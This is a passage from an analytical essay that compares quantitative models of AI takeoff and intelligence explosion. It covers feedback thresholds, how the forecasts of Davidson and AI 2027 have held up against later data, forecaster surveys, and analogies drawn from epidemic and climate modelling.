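*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) includes a similar delay in a more general model. In this model, an improvement sets off larger ones if the strength of the feedback, divided by the rate at which research gets harder, is above 1. In the standard software loop, this ratio is $r$. The delay limits the pace without changing the threshold. The effect of a small improvement, measured in doublings, can grow by at most a factor of $r$ during each delay, however much money and computation go into research. With an $r$ of 1.39 and the half-year delay that Burtsev assumes, the effect can grow by at most a factor of about 1.9 a year.

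Burtsev chose half a year as a plausible figure and had no direct estimates for the strength of the feedback or the rise in difficulty. In his simulations, going from human-level AI to superintelligence takes 72 years without feedback and less than six months with the strongest feedback he tries. These results illustrate how the equations behave and are not forecasts of dates.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates how much retraining would slow an otherwise accelerating loop. In its central case, the pace of research doubles after every five doublings of software, as it does with $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.4$. For the whole loop to run twice as fast, training must also take half as long. Developers can achieve this by using one more doubling of software to train an equally capable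 model with half the computation, instead of a better model with the same computation. The pace then doubles after every six doublings of software. Each doubling takes 11% less time than the last instead of 13%, so if the first takes a month, the singularity comes after 9.2 months instead of 7.7.

Retraining matters much more in a simulation from the same note, where AI takes over research suddenly, while a training run still lasts 100 days. If the pace of research doubles with every three doublings of software, software becomes infinite after 5 months without retraining and 16 months with it. Starting with a 30-day training run reduces the 16 months to 10. The effect is smaller in the theoretical calculation because it assumes that developers have already been shortening their training runs as research gradually sped up.

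Forethought concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration without stopping it. The explosion looks unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs become much shorter beforehand or AI improves a lot in ways that don't require retraining, such as better tools or more efficient use of chips. This is compatible with Ord's theorem, because the note's calculations reach infinity by setting no minimum on the time needed to improve and retrain a model. A minimum would remove the infinity, but growth could still accelerate for a long time before the time needed fell to that minimum.

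### What a limited range of data can show

Whether growth ends in a singularity depends on $f$ over its entire range, but researchers can measure only a small part of it. Faster growth at one level of capability can offset slower growth at another, and vice versa. Ord therefore argues that an elasticity above 1, which Cunningham and colleagues test for, can't confirm that AI is heading for a singularity, and an elasticity below 1 can't rule it out. He still counts such measurements as limited evidence.

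Estimates of the elasticity might do little to settle whether growth is explosive. If $A$ grows at a rate of $A \log A$, the elasticity of that rate is $1 + 1/\ln A$, which falls from 1.14 to 1.07 as $A$ goes from a thousand to a million. A researcher with noisy data from that range might reasonably report a constant elasticity of 1.1. But a growth rate of $A^{1.1}$ would make $A$ infinite by a definite date, which never happens under $A \log A$.

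Rising growth rates are just as ambiguous. Suppose AI's capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability follows $e^{0.05t^2}$, with $t$ in months, and is always finite, although someone used to power laws might expect a singularity. titotal fitted a curve of this kind to METR's time horizons, and it matched them almost as well as the shrinking doubling times of *AI 2027* did.

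Li and colleagues found that detecting acceleration can take a long time even under ideal conditions. They consider an observer who sees every improvement as it arrives and only has to distinguish steady exponential growth from a power law of known strength. Using the same illustrative numbers as before, but with no delay, they calculated how long the observer would need to decide with a 5% chance of error. If each improvement makes the software 1% better, the observer needs 130 improvements, which take under seven months and leave about ten months before the singularity. If each improvement makes the software twice as good, the observer needs only nine, but these take more than 17 months and leave less than two months. Real observers would do worse, since they see only occasional model releases and don't know the strength of the acceleration in advance.

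Ord suggests that regulators could ask leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the initial training of a model and for the reinforcement learning that follows. Companies already know how long these steps take. Regulators would then know whether generation times were getting shorter, though not how short they could become.

### Infinite on one measure only

The shape of the curve also depends on what $A$ measures. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line, but an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, defined so that one player's odds of beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. The programs' strength has therefore grown roughly exponentially. A modeller could make AI progress look faster or slower than exponential just by changing the scale. Taking a logarithm doesn't affect whether there is a singularity, though,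 because if a quantity becomes infinite by some date, so does its logarithm.

Other changes of measure do affect it. Suppose an AI makes mistakes at random, on average once every ten hours of work. It will complete about 90% of one-hour tasks without an error. At one mistake every hundred hours, it will complete 99%. If the average time between mistakes becomes infinite, the success rate reaches 100%, which is a possible value.

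Ord thinks METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the time between mistakes. An infinite horizon would then mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer task that METR tests, however long the task. Such an AI might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples, and another AI might solve far harder problems with less computation. This makes the infinite horizons in the AI Futures forecasts less absurd than titotal suggested, but also weaker evidence of an intelligence explosion. Ord doubts that a growing horizon would do much to shorten the generation time, because the horizon measures how long a task an AI can handle, not how quickly the AI works. This objection matters more for the AI Futures Model's date for the automated coder than for its takeoff stage, which depends on research taste and software.

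Effective compute has a similar weakness. Even with unlimited computation, AI might stop improving at tasks where a computer can't check the answers. Using the amount of research AI has automated instead wouldn't avoid the problem, because researchers haven't agreed on how to measure it, as Tadepalli points out.

### From human speed to machine speed

Some passes around the feedback loop already take only seconds, such as when an AI rewrites its own scaffold, the software that manages its prompts and tools. But Ord expects the gains to run out quickly unless the underlying model also improves, which takes months. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. Automated research could shorten all of these times, but probably not to zero.

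He therefore thinks an explosion might go through several phases. While people do the research, AI improves exponentially at human speed. As AI takes over, the passes get shorter and growth accelerates. Once the passes can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, provided each pass still improves AI by the same proportion. If each pass doubles capability and the time per pass falls from a year to a month, growth goes from twofold a year to about 4,000-fold. Eventually limits on chips, algorithms or training data stop further improvement, and capability levels off, perhaps far below any ultimate limit on intelligence.

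On this picture, a model with shrinking doubling times could fit the accelerating phase well and then badly overestimate what follows.

Modellers can fairly reply that they don't expect infinite progress either. For instance, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* stops software progress at a ceiling of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Ord accepts that a model can be useful over a limited range, and points out that a curve heading for a singularity might fit only briefly but cover an enormous range of capability in that time.

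That defence is weakest for the last part of the range. In the earlier example with a one-month first doubling, the last 10 of 16 OOMs took only two weeks. If a pass took even one week, each of those two passes would have to make software 100,000 times better. The equation contains no generation time, so it doesn't show that each pass would have to improve software far more during the last 10 OOMs than during the first few.

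In an interview with Wiblin (2026), recorded in July, Ord said that AI improving itself probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. His theorem can't establish that, because it only concerns whether growth reaches infinity. He also doesn't think AI research has to keep accelerating to be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster and then never sped it up again, each year would still bring as much progress as a decade of research at the human pace.

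## How the models have fared against events, and how similar models fare in other sciences

Nobody can yet check a forecast of how long takeoff lasts, because no takeoff has occurred. But researchers can compare a model's inputs with later measurements, compare its short-range predictions with events, and check whether its equations reproduce the past. titotal checked the *AI 2027* model against the past and found it implied that AI was slowing research down in 2022. Researchers can't test how the feedback loop behaves once AI does most of the research, and this behavior largely determines whether takeoff is fast or slow.

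### Davidson's inputs, three years later

Davidson's forecast was roughly right about computing power but badly underestimated software progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the growth rates that he and Cotra assumed with Epoch AI's later measurements. Both were close on spending and the price of computation. But they expected software efficiency to grow by about 30% a year, and it grew by about 200%, which means it doubled about four times as often as they expected.

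The table also shows the faster growth that Davidson expected after investors "wake up" to AI's value. His figures for physical computation are his totals divided by the growth of software.

| Growth per year | Davidson's model | Later measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | 1.3 times, rising to 1.4 after the wake-up | 3 times |
| Physical computation in the largest training run | About 3.7 times just after the wake-up, then 1.8 | 3.6 times |
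| Effective compute | About 5 times just after the wake-up, then 2.5 | 10.7 times |

At the measured rate, an effective compute gap of 4 orders of magnitude would take about four years to close without help from AI, instead of the eight Davidson calculated.

Similarly, Cunningham and colleagues report that the computation needed to match GPT-2's performance fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Even at Davidson's post-wake-up rate, it would have fallen only about ninefold over the same period.

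The error began with the choice of evidence. Cotra relied mainly on OpenAI's study of image recognition, in which researchers retrained six models to the level that a system called AlexNet had reached in 2012. The computation needed to reach that level fell 44-fold in seven years. Astral Codex Ten argues that AlexNet's level was an easy target for which researchers had already found the simplest improvements, while progress on the hardest tasks was much faster. Cotra and Davidson made the error worse by adjusting the estimate downwards. Cotra said she had spent less time on this input than on any other major part of her model.

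The new figure corrects an input but doesn't test the equation for research. A threefold yearly improvement in software implies a return to research, $r$, of 1.25 if research effort grows 2.4-fold a year, but nearly 5 if effort grows by 25%. Davidson's model takes the growth of human effort as given, so a user can match the new measurement by raising that growth without changing $r$.

The model originally predicted AGI in 2040 with Davidson's preferred settings. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the updated medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and Astral Codex Ten reports a recalculation that gives 2030. Measured growth rates account for about half of that ten-year shift. The rest comes from a guess that AI could already do 2.5% of AI research tasks in 2024, which lowers the training requirement for AGI from $10^{36}$ operations to about $2 \times 10^{32}$.

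Revising the inputs can therefore move a model's forecast by ten years within a few years of publication, which is a reason to distrust the spread of the original forecasts as well as their medians. Cotra's report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. The comparison can't test Davidson's main addition to her work, the help AI gives to its own development, because that help had too little effect in these years.

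### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* includes many specific predictions in its story so that its forecasters can check them later. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the story's first year with what happened. For each of 15 quantitative predictions, it estimates how fast events moved relative to the story, where 1 means that they kept pace and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast.

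OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when the story came out in April 2025. In the story, valuations reached $500 billion in June, but OpenAI's did not reach that level until October. The real increase took six months instead of two, about a third of the story's pace.

| Prediction | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
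| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The forecasters put overall progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace, averaging within categories first and then across them. Averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They prefer the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions concern computation, which they consider less informative than what AI can do with it. That is reasonable, but the choice of average changes the result by up to 19 percentage points.

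The score for time horizons depends even more on the choice of comparison. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation that reaches a superhuman coder in early 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve the forecasters published alongside the story.

The prediction most relevant to the feedback loop is how much AI speeds up research on AI software. The forecasters judged this to be behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate for the start of 2025. METR had since run a trial in which software developers took longer with AI tools than without them. A commenter in AI Futures Project (2026), apparently one of the forecasters, says that the speed-up grew significantly during 2025 and that this method arguably grades the story too harshly. The grade is a comparison of the forecasters' old and new guesses, because nobody has measured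 the speed-up inside an AI company well enough to replace those guesses.

If events keep moving at 65% of the story's pace, the story's 2027 takeoff would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The forecasters expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, and after allowing for this they got mid-2028 to mid-2030. The group's estimates of the pace later rose to "more like 75%" in July 2026 and 70–90% in August.

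These ratios are useful for checking whether events are ahead of or behind the story's timeline. They are very weak evidence about whether its mechanism is right, because AI contributes little to research in the part of the story that they cover. For example, if AI's time horizon keeps doubling every 4.5 months, it grows fourfold in nine months, compared with 4.3-fold on the accelerating curve from the *AI 2027* forecast. That difference is far smaller than METR's margin of error.

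Stretching the story's timeline also assumes that real progress will follow the same curve at a different speed. If the feedback loop is weaker than the forecasters think, the ratio could stay near 1 for years and then fall sharply. A strengthening loop would produce a rise like the one since the first grading, but so could higher investment or a change in how the forecasters judged progress.

The predictions for the end of 2026 are more demanding. In the story, AI has by then made research on AI software 1.9 times as fast, and the leading company has annualised revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. The research speed-up is closely related to the feedback loop but hard to check, and revenue, which is easy to check, is only loosely related to it. The forecasters doubt that the evidence by the end of 2026 will let anyone say with much confidence whether takeoff will begin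 in 2027.

### Forecasts made by judgement

A model is worth its complexity only if it does better than informed people who forecast without one. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted AI's progress during 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
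|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasters came close on the first two measures and underestimated revenue by nearly half. *AI 2027*'s revenue forecast was more accurate, though it was published later and covered only one company. Both forecasts of progress on SWE-bench were too high.

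People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected such machines later. A year of accurate forecasts therefore doesn't show which group has the better view of takeoff. A forecaster can predict next year's scores correctly and still be wrong about what they mean for research.

METR (2025) asked about acceleration directly in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress, and ten "superforecasters" with excellent records on general questions, estimated the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If it grew tenfold a year in those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year to match that growth in two.

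The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Both groups thought a faster build-up of physical computation was unlikely and that any acceleration would most likely come from improvements made after a model's initial training.

METR then asked how certain discoveries would change their answers:

- If AI beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians would be 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters.
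- If AI beat people at RE-Bench's day-long tasks, neither group would change its forecast much, because many already expected this by 2027.
- If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts would consider a threefold acceleration more likely than not. Some superforecasters would remain much more sceptical.

The experts' last answer fits fairly well with Davidson and Houlden's 60% chance of more than three years' progress in under a year once AI does all AI research. But agreement between forecasters does not confirm either forecast, and some of the experts probably knew the models. The medians are also fragile, because there were 18 participants and some of them differed by several orders of magnitude on the same question. The groups disagreed far more about consequences. For unprecedented events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, the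 superforecasters' medians were all below 0.5%, and the experts' were all above 18%.

A newer forecast may soon help separate judgement from trend fitting. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. METR has already measured a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, which suggests an 80% horizon of around three or four hours. If horizons keep doubling every four months or so, the 80% horizon would reach eight hours within a year of that measurement, though METR would need enough long tasks to measure it.

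### Scores from epidemic forecasting

Epidemiologists have compared mechanistic and statistical forecasts far more thoroughly. Their mechanistic models describe how a disease passes from person to person, while their statistical models extend patterns in the number of cases. *Real-time forecasting of infectious disease dynamics with a stochastic semi-mechanistic model* describes a hybrid of the two that produced weekly Ebola forecasts for health planners from November 2014. Its equations included known features of the disease, such as the incubation period. Nobody knew exactly what was driving transmission, so the modellers let the transmission rate vary randomly over time and estimated it from the data.

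Epidemics and the AI research loop have a similar structure. An outbreak grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average, and dies out if they infect fewer. When this number is near 1, a small error in it can change the forecast completely, just as a small error in $r$ can. The time between one infection and the next also limits how quickly the outbreak can grow.

*A collaborative multiyear, multimodel assessment of seasonal influenza forecasting* (Reich, Brooks and colleagues, 2019) compared 22 models over the seven American flu seasons from 2010 to 2017. Each model made weekly forecasts using only the data available at the time. According to UMass Amherst, where Reich works, more than half of the models consistently predicted cases one to three weeks ahead, and the timing and size of the peak, better than the average of past seasons did. The best statistical models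 did about as well as the best mechanistic ones, or slightly better.

Forecasts become less useful quite quickly as they extend further ahead. In *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*, nine of 14 models beat the historical average for national cases one week ahead, but only three did so four weeks ahead. Only one beat it at predicting the week the season would begin, the closest of these targets to the start of takeoff, even though the forecasters had records of many earlier seasons to learn from.

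*The RAPIDD Ebola Forecasting Challenge* (Viboud, Sun and colleagues, 2017) compared eight modelling approaches on 140 targets at five points in time. The real West African epidemic had ended in most places, so the organisers used four simulated outbreaks from a detailed model of individual people in Liberia. This let them control the amount and accuracy of the data the teams saw.

More complex models didn't make better forecasts. Models with few parameters, fitted to a short and recent part of the outbreak, best predicted the number of new cases in the coming weeks. The organisers had generated the outbreaks with a mechanistic model, so a detailed causal model could in principle have matched them closely, but the teams didn't have enough data to estimate all its parts. They did worst on the fourth outbreak, which health workers never brought under control. Cases fell for a while and then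 rose again, and the data were poor.

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub tested models on a new disease in real time. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Estee Cramer and colleagues, 2022) scored 27 models on their forecasts of deaths between April 2020 and October 2021. Two-thirds beat a baseline that kept deaths at their latest level. Errors were three to five times larger 20 weeks ahead than one week ahead. The more accurate models included both mechanistic and statistical ones. An average of the forecasts was more reliable than any single model's forecasts, as it had been for Ebola.

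The two kinds of model again had mixed results in later flu seasons. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* found both kinds among the best performers and among the weaker ones. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* found that expert judgement did about as well as models, although the experts were slightly too inclined to expect small numbers of cases to persist.

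Knowing the mechanism has therefore given epidemiologists little or no consistent advantage in forecasting the next few weeks. It could help more with forecasting AI takeoff, because the conditions behind past trends would change. But the fourth Ebola outbreak suggests that mechanistic models can also fail when an epidemic changes course. Averaging takeoff models would probably help less than averaging epidemic models does, because many takeoff models use Jones's equation and the same few estimates of its parameters.

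Epidemic models also show that a good fit doesn't confirm a mechanism. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, a review of 66 publications, found that researchers using the same data at about the same time had estimated different values for how many people each case infects. One possible reason is that models with different values can fit equally well if their other parameters also differ. Modellers of research have the same difficulty separating $\lambda$ from $\beta$.

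People's reactions can make even a reasonable early forecast wrong. In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 1.4 million Ebola cases by the following January, including unreported ones, if nothing changed. The whole West African epidemic ended with about 28,600 reported cases. International aid and changes in behaviour helped slow it. *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* stresses that such changes are important and that an epidemic's long-term impact is difficult to predict early on. Governments and AI companies might likewise restrict an accelerating feedback loop in AI development, and most takeoff models don't include that response.

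The biggest difference is that epidemiologists have past epidemics to learn from. They can estimate an incubation period from earlier outbreaks, test a model on seven flu seasons and discard it if it predicts worse than the historical average. No earlier takeoff exists from which to estimate $r$ under full automation or calculate a historical average. Even for COVID, forecasters knew how respiratory infections spread and could check their predictions every week, whereas a takeoff model must predict years ahead, across a change that nobody has observed.

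### A similar dispute in climate economics

In that respect, the integrated assessment models of climate economics are a closer comparison. Economists use them to estimate how much harm a tonne of carbon dioxide does, and Epoch AI's GATE adapts this kind of model to AI. In *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?*, the economist Robert Pindyck (2013) argued that they tell us "very little."

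Pindyck objected most strongly to the damage function, which converts a rise in temperature into lost economic output. He called the functions in use arbitrary, with no basis in theory or data. He also thought modellers had to choose some other inputs arbitrarily, such as how much less to value future benefits than present ones, even though these choices have a huge effect on the result. In his view, the models create an illusion of knowledge and provide no information about the risk of catastrophe, which he considered most important.

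A climate damage function based on William Nordhaus's model puts the loss from 2.5°C of warming at about 1.5% of output, and one by Martin Weitzman puts it at about 1.7%. At 6°C, the first gives a loss of 8% and the second 50%. Data from moderate warming can hardly show which is right, just as METR's data couldn't show which of titotal's two curves was right.

John Weyant, who has organised comparisons of such models for decades, argued in *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change* (2017) that their main value is in showing how the parts of the problem interact and which assumptions matter, more than in exact numbers. His argument supports using Davidson's model to find inconsistent beliefs more than it supports quoting the model's median date, which moved by a decade after users changed a few inputs.

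Unlike takeoff modellers, climate modellers can test the physical half of their models against more than a century of temperature records, though their estimates of the damage from extreme warming are still guesses.

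## Do these models reconcile the two methods? The arguments on each side

Takeoff modellers defend their work much as Weyant defends climate models. The AI Futures Project admits that data support only some of its model's parameters and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". But it argues that anyone who forecasts AI has to weigh many considerations against one another, and that a model lets other people see how the forecaster weighed them. Readers can then replace any guess they disagree with and see how the result changes.

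Writing equations down can also expose assumptions the modellers never noticed. The *AI 2027* forecasters say they hadn't realised their old model ignored the rising difficulty of software research. An intuitive forecast could contain the same mistake without anyone being able to find it. However, this mistake still got into a published forecast, and users who only changed the model's inputs wouldn't have found it.

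The group thinks the alternatives are worse. In a 2023 survey, AI academics gave very different median dates for two achievements that sound almost the same: 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for machines that can do every job. The *AI 2027* forecasters similarly defended their earlier model as the least bad one available. But being better than its rivals doesn't show how far a model can be trusted, and titotal prefers the standard of physics, where a model needs a strong theoretical justification or successful tests against data before people take it seriously.

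Another defence is practical. Someone working in AI governance replied to titotal in 2025 that people who ignore a flawed model still rely on another one, usually the unstated assumption that life will go on as before. A policy specialist who expects AGI within a few years might join a government at once, while one who expects it in thirty years might first build up expertise, and no single plan suits both. This is a good reason not to demand certainty before acting, but it doesn't favour a 33-parameter model over a rough guess that AGI might arrive within ten years, since the guess would support the same decisions.

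Davidson argues in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that several of his conclusions hold even for people who reject his framework. One is that takeoff could last less than a year without any sudden jump in ability, which he gives a probability of about 15%. Another is that takeoff won't last more than ten years unless AGI is very hard to build, because AI is already improving quickly. AI that can do 20% of tasks could also add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy, which would attract far more investment in research.

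The general points hold even without the framework, since progress can be steep without being sudden. The probabilities are harder to separate from it, because they depend on how fast effective compute grows. Davidson expects it to grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff, and perhaps a hundredfold. At a hundredfold, AI crosses a 1-OOM gap in six months, while at fivefold it needs nearly six years to cross a 4-OOM gap. Someone who doubts that AI's abilities depend on effective compute has little reason to accept either figure.

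### When the causes behind a trend change

Robert Lucas made a more general argument for modelling causes in his 1976 critique of economic policy models. Suppose unemployment has tended to be low when inflation was high. A government might try to create jobs by raising inflation. But once workers and firms expect higher inflation, they will allow for it in wages and prices, and the old relation may disappear. Lucas concluded that economists can't use relations fitted under one policy to predict the effects of another. He argued that they need to model how people make decisions, using features of those decisions that stay the same when policy changes.

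Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) describes a similar disagreement with Ray Kurzweil in about 2004. Kurzweil expected computing to keep improving along the same trend for decades after AI matched human intelligence. Yudkowsky asked whether AIs that thought thousands of times faster than people would speed up that improvement. Kurzweil answered that faster research by AI was what would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky found this absurd, because human thought had produced the trend and he saw no reason to expect the same trend once AIs were doing the thinking.

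The same objection applies to METR's time horizon, and it is the best reason to prefer a feedback model to a fitted line. But Lucas's argument supports feedback models only if their own parameters stay the same when AI replaces human researchers. $\lambda$ may change, because copies of one AI may duplicate one another's work far more or far less than people do. $\beta$ seems less likely to change, but how hard the remaining ideas are to find may also depend on whether humans or AIs are looking for them. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested these equations against growth of a few percent a year, and growth in an intelligence explosion would be much faster.

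### Starting from theory

Yudkowsky accepts that causes matter, but he doesn't think forecasters know enough about them to predict dates. Most of *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is an imaginary argument with people who estimated AGI's arrival from the human brain or from evolution, ending with Cotra's Bio Anchors report. He argues that the date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building AI, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extend a graph of computing power, but they have no good way to graph knowledge and know almost nothing about how the two combine. In his view, ignorance of any one of the three would ruin the forecast, however carefully somebody had studied the others.

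Yudkowsky compares using brains to estimate how much computation AGI needs with using them to estimate how much energy it needs. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. People can see why that comparison fails because they know roughly how brains and chips use energy. Yudkowsky thinks the comparison based on computation would look equally foolish if people understood how brains and AGI use computation.

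Cotra's report allowed for growing knowledge by assuming that better algorithms halve the required computation every two or three years. Yudkowsky called such inputs "tunable underdetermined parameters" and joked about how neatly they had produced a forecast of thirty years, the traditional forecast for AGI. He also applied the assumption to the past, where it seemed to him to imply that someone using only the methods of 2017, before the Transformer, could have matched GPT-2 with about twice the computation. In later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the older LSTM design needed many times more computation than the Transformer, which gives Yudkowsky some support.

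Defenders of Bio Anchors reply that Cotra estimated when one very expensive method of building AGI would become affordable, without claiming that developers would use it. Somebody might find a cheaper method first, so they read the report as giving a rough latest date for AGI. Yudkowsky had anticipated this argument and answered that it works only if the expensive method would succeed at all. He suspected that a scaled-up version of GPT-3 would stop improving not far above GPT-3's level.

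So far, Cotra's method has held up better than her date. According to Astral Codex Ten, none of the paradigm shifts Yudkowsky expected had happened by 2026, and progress has mostly stayed smooth and measurable. But Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that Yudkowsky had accepted a not entirely serious bet at even odds on 2030, more than twenty years before Cotra's median date. He had argued that either deep learning would succeed soon or researchers would have decades to find something better, so AGI would probably come earlier than Cotra expected. Deep learning has improved quickly, and 2030 now looks like the more reasonable guess. However, his argument doesn't give a date by itself, and he offered few testable numbers.

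The AI Futures Project is more impressed by the older forecasts, and thinks those based on computing power have a surprisingly good record compared with what most people would have said at the time. Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029 since 1999, and since 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given even odds of it by 2028. But Moravec's 1988 forecast of human-level AI by 2010, which is also part of that record, failed, and it is too early to judge the other two.

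Yudkowsky does not oppose equations, though. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he proposed that everyone in the debate write down a curve for the returns on investment in intelligence, so that each side could say which possible curves past observations had ruled out. He hoped that economists would take up the problem, and much of the later work on $r$ does what he asked for.

Yudkowsky also argued that the growth of human ancestors' brains over millions of years is easy to misread. He took it as evidence that larger brains had become more worthwhile, presumably because evolution had found better ways to wire them, rather than as a measurement of how intelligence rises with brain size. If he is right, some of the gain in intelligence came from better "software", and Davidson's comparison of humans with chimpanzees, which treats brain size as the main difference, is a poor guide to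 how much computation separates weaker AI from AGI.

### Starting from tested regularities

The economist Robin Hanson distrusts new theories about distant events, whether or not they come with equations. When he and Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion online in late 2008, Hanson argued that it is easy to invent an abstraction but hard to find out whether it is useful, so people should test abstractions on familiar cases with plenty of data before applying them to unfamiliar ones. He said economists had tested their theories of growth and innovation this way, but Yudkowsky's theory of recursive self-improvement had not been. Yudkowsky answered that human brains had stayed much the same in all the economists' cases, so those cases could reveal little about what happens when the brains doing the research improve.

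Semi-mechanistic models go some way towards satisfying both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Economists had used Jones's equation to describe ordinary research long before anyone applied it to an intelligence explosion, so it meets Hanson's standard fairly well. By letting $L = CA$, modellers add the change that Yudkowsky thought economists were missing. But that step, which creates the feedback loop, has not been tested, and neither has the AI Futures Model's rule for how AI's research taste improves. The forecast will be right only if these additions and the tested equation work together.

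Another argument for simple models is statistical. A formula with many adjustable parameters can fit the noise in a short record along with the real pattern, and then it predicts badly. The simplest models did best in the Ebola forecasting challenge, and METR's 8-parameter model gave results fairly close to those of the 33-parameter AI Futures Model.

The AI Futures Project itself has some sympathy for this view. Its best guess is that extending measured trends has worked better than intuition alone. Its rule of thumb is that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. METR's trend started in 2019, so by this rule it might continue into the early 2030s.

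The group also considers an even simpler forecast, based only on the leading AI companies' revenue and its growth rate. In December 2025 their revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing about 4.1-fold annually. If that growth continued, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Lifland's version of the full model had AI automating all coding in late 2030. The two dates are similar, although they are for different milestones and growth in every earlier fast-growing technology industry slowed long before the industry came to make up most of the economy.

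This favours simple models for predicting when AI will be able to do its own research. But estimating the length of takeoff requires an assumption about the feedback. Even a forecast of steady growth, which seems simple, depends on assuming that the feedback will have no net effect.

### How much the guesses matter

The comparison below helps in judging the criticism that data don't constrain the important parameters. The effects come from different models and concern different results, so they show only roughly which parameters matter most.

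| Parameter | Basis | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of computing power | Past growth measured, future growth judged | Slower expected growth, including in staff, moved the superhuman coder about a year later |
| Yearly improvement in software | Measured, with estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold | Changes the estimated strength of today's loop from 0.21 to 1.18, where 1 is the threshold |
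| Return to research, $r$ | Inferred from human research | Determines whether the basic software loop speeds up or slows down |
| Duplicated effort, $\lambda$ | Mostly judged | At the same $r$, lowering it from 1.4 to 0.6 doubles the time until progress is ten times faster |
| Elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$ | Inferred from company data, with conflicting results | With 100 times the labour, acceleration needs an $r$ above 101 if $\sigma$ is 0.5, but only above 1.1 if $\sigma$ is 2 |
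| Effective compute gap | Judged from AI scaling and animal brains | Without AI's help, takeoff lasts eight years with a gap of 4 OOMs and two or three with a gap of 2 |
| Computation needed to train AGI | Judged, starting from Bio Anchors | Lowering it from $10^{36}$ to $10^{31}$ operations raises Davidson's chance of a takeoff under one year from 25% to 40% |
| How much easier each doubling of the time horizon gets, $d$ | Judged | Moves the automated coder from 2028 to 2049 |
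| Improvement in AI's research taste, $m$ | Inferred from AI's progress at other skills | With Lifland's median $\beta$, better taste alone sustains acceleration if $m$ is above 0.315; his median is 0.248 |

The charge is largely right for takeoff. Modellers have good data on computing power, which helps them predict when AI research might become automated. But they have not directly measured, under takeoff conditions, any of the parameters that determine whether the feedback loop accelerates. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement among experts to this lack of strong evidence.

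Errors in measured parameters can also greatly distort a forecast. In Bio Anchors, the guesses about brains and evolution were ridiculed most, but the highest and lowest partly cancelled out. According to Astral Codex Ten, keeping only the most plausible one would barely change the forecast. The larger error was in software progress, for which Cotra had data. If AI needs 12 more orders of magnitude of effective compute, reaching that target would take nearly 22 years at growth of 3.6-fold a year, which Astral Codex Ten gives as Cotra and Davidson's expectation, but less than 12 years at the measured rate of 10.7-fold. A tenfold error in the target would change the 22-year figure by less than two years.

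### What sensitivity analysis can find

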